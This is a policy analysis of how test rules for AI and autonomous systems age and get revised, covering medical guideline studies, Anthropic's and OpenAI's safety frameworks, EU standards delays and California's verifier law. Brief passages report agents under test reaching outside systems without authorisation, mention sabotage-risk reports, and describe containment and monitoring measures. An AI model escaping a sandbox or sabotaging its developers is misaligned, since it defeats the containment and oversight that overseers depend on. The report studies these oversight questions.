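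In *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation*, defence researchers Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues (2010) proposed PATFrame, a decision-support tool for testing groups of uncrewed systems that work together. It was meant "to predict when a test system needs to adapt", using methods from control theory and from decision-making with several competing goals. The researchers discussed the proposal at a 2009 workshop at Fort Hood in Texas with military testers, whose concerns included unintended behaviour, too much data and a lack of recorded lessons about autonomous systems.

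The paper describes a plan and reports no results, so it is not evidence that such prediction works. It also concerns the test set-up, such as the simulations and instruments, which a team can adapt without changing the written guidance. Still, a tool that predicted when a test range would fall short could give early warning to the people who write the guidance, if those running the tool were required to tell them.

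### How quickly medical guidelines go out of date

Medical researchers have been measuring how guidance ages for much longer. The study usually credited with the three-year rule for reviews is *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), by Paul Shekelle and colleagues. They examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency that were still in circulation. They surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. The search found 6,994 titles, which they narrowed to 173 relevant articles, plus 159 newer guidelines on the same topics.

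Seven of the 17 guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about the last one. They used survival analysis, a method for estimating how long things last when some have not yet failed. They estimated that one guideline in ten was out of date after 3.6 years (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6) and half were out of date after 5.8 years (5.0 to 6.6). They recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

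These figures imply that guidelines go out of date slowly at first. If they did so at a constant rate, and half were out of date by 5.8 years, one in ten would be out of date after about 11 months. The actual estimate was nearly four times as long. New research takes time to plan, run and publish, so a medical guideline is unlikely to be overtaken soon after it is issued.

Other studies looked at individual recommendations, much as the procedure above looks at individual clauses. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive versions of 11 American heart guidelines. Of 619 strong recommendations, the next version kept 80%, weakened or reversed 9% and dropped 11%. The share kept varied widely between guidelines, with 94% kept in one and 15% in another. Overall, 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomised trials were kept, compared with 73.7% of those based on opinion.

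The COVID-19 pandemic provided a faster test. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. These were living guidelines, whose developers searched for new evidence every week and could revise one recommendation without reopening the rest. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about 24 months, whereas an earlier study of ordinary NICE guidelines had found a median life of 60 months. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days and advice on other treatments 775.

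In this study, a recommendation's life ended when NICE updated or withdrew it, which is not necessarily when it became wrong. Some updates only corrected links or wording. Only 42 days separated the median lifespan from the point by which three quarters of recommendations had ended, which suggests that NICE withdrew many of them in batches. The figures therefore reflect both how NICE managed its advice and how fast medical knowledge changed.

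The heart and COVID-19 studies seem to conflict on whether stronger evidence makes a recommendation last longer. In the pandemic, recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 for those based on the committee's consensus. This is partly because most of the consensus advice concerned how to organise services. But the difference remained among treatments alone (205 days against 354), probably because early drug advice rested on a few trials while many more were under way. Strong evidence makes a recommendation last when findings in the field are stable, but it helps less when new results arrive every week. Guidance based on a detection rate measured on last year's autonomous vehicle is closer to the second case.

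Finding out which recommendations are out of date can take a lot of work. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, a full search for four Spanish guidelines retrieved 39,136 references. The researchers identified 69 key references for a random sample of 113 of the guidelines' 249 recommendations, and 25 of the sampled recommendations potentially needed an update. Even allowing for the fact that the search covered all 249 recommendations, only about one reference in several hundred was key.

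In *When should clinical guidelines be updated?*, Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) proposed a check that needs fewer resources, combining the opinions of experts from several disciplines with a limited search. They were also wary of fixed review dates, which waste effort when a field changes slowly and come too late when it changes quickly. Organisations may also miss the dates they set. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* reports that 14 of 35 handbooks advised a review within two or three years, but that guideline developers found such timetables hard to meet. The nine NICE guidelines analysed in *Updated recommendations* had a median gap of 7.2 years between versions.

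Much of this method would suit test guidance. Reviewers can ask the original drafters what has changed, if they can still find them, and then have outside experts look for what the drafters missed. They can work clause by clause and spend most of their time on the clauses likely to become outdated soonest. The American agency's verdicts are also a useful model. AHRQ (2002) records a recommendation to withdraw almost half of the guidelines, add information to six and leave three in circulation. Adding a warning takes much less work than rewriting a clause, and it reaches testers sooner.

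The living guidelines also show that an organisation can revise quickly if it keeps a team ready. NICE published updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them, whereas the Pentagon's normal schedule allows 98 working days after drafting for a partial change. NICE had a panel of experts on call and could reuse data that other organisations had collected. Its 29-day average includes withdrawals, which are presumably faster than writing new advice.

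The three-year review interval is too long for AI agents. If their time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles nine times between reviews, a 512-fold increase. There may also be no grace period, because a software update can give a system a new ability overnight, before anyone has published a study of it.

Medical reviewers can also find most of their evidence in journals, whereas much of the evidence about a weapon or a commercial AI model is secret. An outside expert who searches the literature may find nothing and wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Test guidance also differs from medical guidelines because developers read it and design their systems to pass. A clause can therefore start to fail because people have followed it, even if the technology has not changed.

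## How have AI developers revised their own test rules?

The companies that build AI models write much of the guidance for testing them, so the people who set the passing standard usually want the model to pass. These companies also revise their guidance far more often than the Pentagon or a medical panel does. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Five came out in 2026. OpenAI published the first version of its counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

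Both sets of rules are voluntary, but frameworks like them served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

### From fixed tasks to written arguments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. One capability it tested for was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The test used a set of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months and leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold scale-up of the model.

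After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules, and its policy page lists four shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, which nobody knew how to predict with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these shortcomings had created more than minimal risk.

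The October 2024 version loosened the rules on each of these points except the third. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons in its changelog. Staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests named in advance. The best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand had become impractical. The interval between full assessments grew from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of better methods. Informal estimates replaced the sixfold margin.

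Anthropic also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reached it, staff would test the model further and speed up their work on safeguards, but stricter safeguards would no longer be required automatically. The company had concluded that the abilities it had in mind in 2023 did not justify the stricter standard.

The original tasks would soon have become outdated anyway. METR's January 2026 measurements put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at more than five hours, in the middle of the tasks' two-to-eight-hour range.

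### When tests can no longer rule out a threshold

If a model fails tests like these, whose tasks are much easier than the dangerous work, testers can be fairly confident that it cannot do that work. If it passes, the tests are saturated and can no longer help show that the model is safe, though passing does not show that it is dangerous.

In March 2025 Anthropic set two capability thresholds for AI research, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had made the same point in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the documents it publishes about each model's tests and risks. Because it did not want to rely only on those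 judgements, it acted as if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 reorganised the whole policy around regular risk reports. Anthropic now has to publish one every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The current policy has no separate threshold for entry-level research.

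The first of these reports also relied on subjective evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence did not adequately show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had used a weak survey of its own staff and counted a missing answer as a negative one. By the second report in August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low.

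### Measuring acceleration

The current policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. To qualify, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

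Doubling the rate means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. Suppose that an ordinary year brings the equivalent of a G-fold scale-up and the year being measured brings an S-fold one. The acceleration is then

A = log S / log G

In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold scale-up. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years of growth into one, which requires an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). An 18-fold scale-up, twice the ordinary figure, would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

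The measure also differs from researchers' productivity. The Indian Express reports that in METR's investigation of Anthropic, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for the models themselves. Staff may overestimate their own productivity, but even a real twelvefold gain might not double the rate of progress if other parts of the work still take as long as before.

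Acceleration is harder to saturate than a set of tasks because a rate has no maximum. The measure can still stop working if the benchmarks used to calculate it become saturated, so somebody has to keep adding tests that the newest models fail.

The disadvantage of measuring progress over the previous 12 months is that evaluators detect an acceleration late. If progress doubled in speed on 1 January, they would measure only 1.5 times the earlier rate on 1 July. They would not see the full doubling until the end of December, after two ordinary years' worth of progress. A shorter period would reveal the change sooner, but the estimate would be noisier because it would include fewer models. Even METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the rate has doubled.

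Benchmark scores also show a faster trend only after the research behind the new models has taken place, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. He traces how Anthropic's warning to investors changed as it prepared to sell shares. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's expected progress.

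Months earlier, outside reviewers had thought it was a close call whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the November findings that the threshold did look crossed.

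The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the benchmark trend is complete, but outsiders cannot easily check what it expects. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other companies, which would make the risks worse. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

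Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic's plans for this stage include keeping records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats. If a risk report on a model that crosses the threshold is significantly redacted, at least one outside reviewer must examine a fuller version. But the November announcement was about expected models and the overall rate of progress, so it is unclear whether any existing model requires this review. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

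### OpenAI's framework

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The 2023 version had a broader category for model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI kept tracking self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research.

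Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company also no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes another new clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

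In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached outside systems without authorisation, and Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* mentions that agents under test at Anthropic did too. These events exposed a different weakness in the test rules, which had assumed that a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, would contain a model while people found out how dangerous it was. If that assumption is false, the test itself can do harm, and safeguards that begin at release come too late.

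On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring was adding about 20% to the company's computing costs. There was some doubt about who would apply the rules. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

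Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using the existing levels. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier thought only that the model might reach that level. In September it also proposed requiring safety cases, also called assurance cases, before frontier training runs could continue.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what the company has adopted since the July incident:

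- It has introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.
- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers.
- Frontier models train without live internet access.
- OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.
- Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment, so that staff can find weaknesses in it.

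These changes adopt much of the September proposal. But the safety reviews take place between stages, whereas the proposal concerned runs still in progress. The post also describes company practice, which OpenAI can change more easily than a formal framework. As far as public sources show, OpenAI had not published the rewritten framework by early December. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, shows that the company was still rating models on the old scale on 5 November.

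By mid-November, Anthropic had not published a new version of its policy in response to its own incidents. The July version took effect three weeks before Anthropic disclosed the incidents. That version's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found the omission odd but accepted that there is an argument for it if cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves.

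### The dropped pledge to pause

The sharpest dispute is over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the pledge to pause with a commitment to delay development only in certain circumstances. One is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Another is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match their safeguards.

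Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, cites the change as one reason he doubts the company's commitment to safety. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he objects that the company has abandoned its "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" if it could not give enough assurance about risk. A promise like this matters most when it is hard to keep. If the pledge had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that condition into the first version.

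Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. First, overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid. Anthropic (2026) also said, when announcing the new version, that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

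Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with examples of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying the release of Mythos and filtering biological content aggressively. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing it and proposes legal speed limits. His examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts costs voluntarily, but they do not replace a rule that outsiders could have used to check whether the company was keeping its word.

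### Telling an update from a weakening

One way to classify a revision is to apply the old and new rules to the same past case, using only what people knew at the time. If both rules give the same decision, the revision is probably a clarification. When the decisions differ, the revision is an update if evidence shows that the old rule misjudged the danger or measured it badly. It is a weakening if the new rule permits more although nobody has shown that the model is less dangerous or that the old measurement was wrong.

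Where no past case exists, a hypothetical one has to do.

| Revision | Case | Old rule | New rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: six months between tests | Tests finished three days late | Breach | Allowed | Rushed tests were worse |
| Anthropic, 2026: no entry-level research threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold, though hard to rule out | Risk report required | Single thresholds had become hard to assess |
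| Anthropic, 2026: conditional pledge | Safeguards fall behind while rivals continue | Pause | May continue, unless a condition applies | A lone pause could make the world less safe |
| OpenAI, 2025: persuasion dropped | A model that could persuade almost anyone | Critical level | Outside the framework | Not a severe harm as defined |
| OpenAI, 2026: tighter containment | A capable model in training | Sandbox could be enough | Monitoring and no live internet | Sandboxing alone had failed |

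The tighter containment is clearly an update, since an incident had disproved the old assumption. The longer interval is probably one too. It would have excused Anthropic's own late tests, which is suspicious, but the three-day delay made little difference to the risk, and the company explained how the schedule was harming the tests. Opus 4.6 is a mixed case. Dropping the threshold removed a clear limit, but Anthropic had already written a risk analysis for the model, and the new policy makes such analyses routine. Dropping persuasion looks more like a weakening, because redefining severe harm does not make a highly persuasive model less dangerous.

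By this test, Anthropic's conditional pledge weakens what it promised about its own models. Anthropic did not claim that those models were less dangerous than it had thought. The change may still be justified if pausing alone would increase the total risk, but that depends on whether rivals would follow, how much a pause by a leading company would slow the field, and how valuable that company's safety research is. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so there is no past case to judge by.

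The timing is also inconclusive. Anthropic dropped the pledge two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out that its model had reached a threshold, which looks convenient. But one of the people who led the rewrite had already been pushing for it for about a year.

Changes to a baseline are harder to judge. Version 3.0 described dramatic acceleration as making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The July policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace achieved without significant help from AI. In an invented example, a capability index rises 10 points a year until 2024, 15 points in 2025 because of extra computing power, and 24 points in 2026 with AI doing much of the research. Progress in 2026 is 2.4 times the older pace, which meets the twofold threshold, but only 1.6 times the 2025 pace, which does not.

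Anthropic has a good reason for the newer baseline. It wants to detect AI speeding up its own development, and extra computing power is a different cause of faster progress. However, the result then depends on Anthropic's judgement that AI contributed little in 2025. Anthropic was fairly confident of this in August, but the redactions make that confidence hard to check.

The test also works only if the rules give a definite answer. Under the 2023 policy, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had run the required tests and whether the safeguards were in place. In the current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and it acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes such an argument good. Two reviewers could apply the same text to the same model and reach opposite decisions, which makes it hard to show that a later version of the policy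 is weaker. A company could reduce this problem by publishing with each new version how it would have decided several past cases and why any decision had changed.

Anthropic already keeps part of such a record for its safety goals. In its policy, the company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal the company completed or meaningfully changed. For example, Anthropic planned in February to match the combined results of its outside bug hunters by 1 January 2027 and reported doing so on 6 October 2026.

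## Who should revise test guidance, and how often?

AI developers can revise their test guidance within months, but they have a stake in the results. Standards bodies and government departments usually have less of a stake but take much longer. Guidance for autonomous systems needs an owner who is both quick and independent, and who is required to revise it on a schedule.

Three kinds of schedule are common. With fixed intervals, the owner reviews the guidance on set dates. With a review trigger, an event named in advance, such as a model reaching a stated score, requires an early review. With continuous maintenance, as in living medical guidelines, a standing team revises individual clauses whenever it finds a reason to.

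### What each interval implies

The table shows how much AI agents' time horizon grows over each interval if it doubles every four months or, on the slower trend, every seven.

| Interval | Example | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Revisions of the AIUC-1 standard | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | The review of military AI guidance that President Trump ordered in 2026 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
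| 2 years | Life of a temporary Pentagon memorandum | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | Technical specifications from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years | Full ISO standards | about 33,000-fold | about 380-fold |

These figures are extrapolations, and the longest are not credible forecasts. A one-hour horizon that grew 33,000-fold would equal about 16 years of one person's work, which no existing test could measure. But even on the slower trend, five years is far too long to wait before revising a clause that depends on what an agent can do.

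ISO's five-year limit also applies to reviewing a standard, not to publishing a new text. Its national members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, and they can start a review earlier. The EU's AI Act sets no interval for reviewing the code of practice on general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It tells the EU's AI Office to encourage reviews "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge.

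Drafting time adds to the delay. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) of the University of Oxford, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, put the development time of an ISO standard at 18, 24 or 36 months. Suppose that drafters settle their technical assumptions when they start writing, publish after D months and begin a review I months later. If the replacement also takes D months, the old assumptions will have reached an age of

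A = I + 2D

by the time it appears. With a five-year interval and two years of drafting, A is nine years. Reviewing every year instead cuts it to five years, which is still too long. Reviewing every year and drafting in three months cuts it to 18 months. An organisation that drafts slowly therefore gains little from promising frequent reviews.

A review trigger has to allow for drafting time too. If a test suite works up to a horizon of C, the horizon doubles every T months and a replacement takes D months, work must start when the best model's horizon reaches

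H = C / 2^(D/T)

If a suite works up to a horizon of 16 hours and takes a year to replace, and the horizon doubles every four months, its owner needs to start replacing it when the horizon reaches two hours. Scores won't yet cluster near the top at that point, so an owner who waits until they do will start too late. A team that can replace the suite in three months can wait until the horizon reaches about nine and a half hours.

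Triggers work only if somebody measures the event and has a duty to respond. A fixed date is a useful backstop because it forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change. Continuous maintenance catches more changes, but the organisation has to pay a team even in quiet periods. It makes most sense for test cases and pass marks. For the underlying duty, it makes more sense to use a trigger, with a yearly review in case the trigger fails.

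### Can standards bodies do the work?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. The interviewees included people from standards bodies, competing organisations such as industry consortia, and governments and companies that use standards. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this range because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them.

The study focuses on one case, standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models. Much of the earlier work dealt with AI that sorts people into categories, such as applicants to interview or reject, so a tester could compare the share selected from each demographic group. But a language model writes text for many purposes, so there is often no selection rate to compare. Experts had not agreed on what to measure instead, and a standards body cannot pass a standard without consensus.

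Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle settled matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leave leading-edge technical ones to "regulatory intermediaries". These are organisations that work out the details of a rule for the body that made it. Candidates include government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. A standard for shipping containers can give manufacturers all the dimensions and performance requirements they need, whereas a standard for advanced AI might require an evaluation but leave the tests themselves to another document.

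The study also considers making the traditional bodies faster. ISO has a procedure that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, but the procedure is still slow compared with AI development, and its lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to write rules that suit them.

New bodies could replace the traditional ones, as happened when ISO tried to write internet standards and lost out to the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. But companies had a commercial reason to follow internet standards, because their products had to connect with everyone else's. A company can sell an AI system that harms other people without losing its customers, so safety standards need outside pressure. Roberts and Ziosi think the traditional bodies can help apply that pressure, because governments already rely on them and certification schemes already exist.

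Their evidence has limits. They did not intend the case to represent all AI standards, and fairness is unusually hard to agree on. One interviewee pointed out that a standard built on the American "four-fifths rule" would be illegal to use in Britain. That rule treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. Engineers may agree more easily on whether an uncrewed boat stays inside its assigned area. An ISO research grant supported the study, though the study's conclusion would narrow ISO's role.

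According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, Chris Meserole also considered the four to five years spent on an international standard for AI risk management far too long. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes its own guidance, so he speaks partly as a competitor.

Splitting the work also means that a standard becomes outdated if another organisation stops maintaining a benchmark it cites. MLCommons has a formal link to the main international committee on AI standards, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the committee's ties with the AI safety institutes appeared weak.

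### Europe's late standards

The European Union had already split the work in this way. Its AI Act places general duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were to supply the technical detail. A company that followed their standards would be presumed to meet the corresponding duties.

The European Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, but the organisations missed that deadline. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) and moved those duties to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery by a year, to 2 August 2028.

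The missing standards were a main reason for the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says lawmakers wanted companies to have standards, common specifications and guidelines before the duties began. The Commission's first proposal is stronger evidence, because under it the start of the duties would have depended on standards being available. Lawmakers dropped this condition, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

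But the missing standards did not force the delay. The standards are voluntary, so a company can show compliance in other ways. The Act also lets the Commission write common specifications when suitable standards are missing. Lawmakers chose to wait as part of a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. The Commission was also responsible for some of the guidelines that companies lacked.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold during the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems. This is only a rough indication, since most recruitment software is not an AI agent. Still, the case shows a weakness in pairing a stable duty with a revisable annex. If the annex is late, officials may suspend the duty as well.

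### Zero drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to shorten the early stages of drafting standards. In its pilot "zero drafts" project, it gathers views from interested people and writes a preliminary text, which a standards body can use as its starting point. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that standards bodies could use such drafts more, but don't say how much time the drafts save.

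Even with a zero draft, a committee still has to reach consensus, which is the slowest part. If the draft cut a two-year project to 18 months, the time horizon would still grow about 23-fold in that time.

It may help with another problem the interviewees described. When standards bodies invited more people, many could not attend regularly, and newcomers reopened questions the committee had almost settled. People could have some of these arguments before the formal work begins. But some civil society representatives doubted that commenting on drafts would give them real influence, since the committee still makes the decisions.

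### What California enacted

An independent verification organisation is a government-approved private body that checks AI systems or developers against set requirements. Supporters expect such bodies to adapt faster than legislators can. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, calling them "dynamic institutions".

The bill changed substantially before Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The table compares the early version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

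| Subject | Version of March 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
| How long approval lasts | Three years, renewable | No stated period |
| Verifier's methods become obsolete | The state may revoke approval | Not among the listed grounds for suspension or termination |
| Effect in an injury lawsuit | Certification gives a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | An audit to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |

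Legislators weakened the legal defence in stages, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. They also considered a new state commission on AI safety, then dropped it. The enacted law does not require any developer to use a verifier.

By 1 January 2028, the agency must set out how verifiers can apply and how it will choose, suspend and remove them. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also "regularly review" its criteria and revise them to reflect technological developments, among other things. The law sets no interval or trigger for these reviews, so an official could argue that one review in four years is regular.

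Losing the explicit rule on obsolete methods matters, though the agency may be able to fill the gap. The agency must consider conduct that reasonably calls a verifier's competence into question, and using a useless test might qualify. Dropping the legal defence was an improvement in one respect, because developers can no longer use an outdated certificate as a defence, but it also gives them less reason to seek a certificate. TechNet, a technology trade group, had already complained in January that the bill lacked clear incentives.

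Each verifier must report every year on its standards and methods, starting no sooner than 12 months after its approval. If the agency waits until its deadline of 1 January 2028 to approve the first verifiers, their first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest. That is nearly 28 months after the governor signed the law, or about seven doublings at four months each.

Other American laws and bills set definite intervals. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list an Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 and a bill in Congress that would require assessments every six months. These intervals govern how often somebody checks a developer but don't require anyone to update the checks, so a verifier could run the same outdated test twice a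 year. An Ohio bill comes closer to addressing this, because it would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods became obsolete.

### Competition to be lenient

A developer that can choose its verifier will tend to prefer a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks sold, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many risky securities ended up with the top rating.

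California's law forbids payments that depend on the result and requires that verifiers not be controlled by the company they assess. But the law allows the company to pay its verifier market rates and does not stop it from choosing the verifier. A verifier that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient even if the contract mentions no particular result.

Trying several verifiers and publishing only the best result distorts the evidence even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a flawed system has a 20% chance of passing any one verifier's tests by luck, and the results are independent. If the developer tries three verifiers, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Requiring the developer to disclose every assessment it began would make the practice harder to hide.

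Kalkar and colleagues would not let companies choose their verifiers. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would select and pay the verifiers. A company could object to a verifier's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but could not pick a replacement. This is a stronger safeguard than a ban on conditional payments, though legislators would have to create the fund and keep the administrator independent. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may gain from a larger role for outside evaluators.

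Capture, in which an industry gains control of the people meant to check it, can happen without money. Kalkar and colleagues warn that qualified evaluators are few, often know the developers' staff socially and may share their views about which risks matter. The same small circle also writes much of the advice. The insurance report by Trout and colleagues lists contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fathom alongside insurers and academics. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Drafters need the engineers' knowledge, but the agency should not let the engineers decide what counts as a pass.

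### Spotting a verifier that has fallen behind

Even an honest verifier can end up using outdated methods. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading companies. They add that a method can become invalid even when the system has not changed, because new evidence may reveal behaviour that the method misses. They leave open how often verifiers should update their methods and how an overseer could detect a verifier that has failed to do so.

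Forensic laboratories give analysts cases with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing individual evaluators by mixing such cases into their routine work without telling them. An overseer could test a whole verification organisation in the same way, using systems with both familiar faults and faults that researchers discovered in the last six months.

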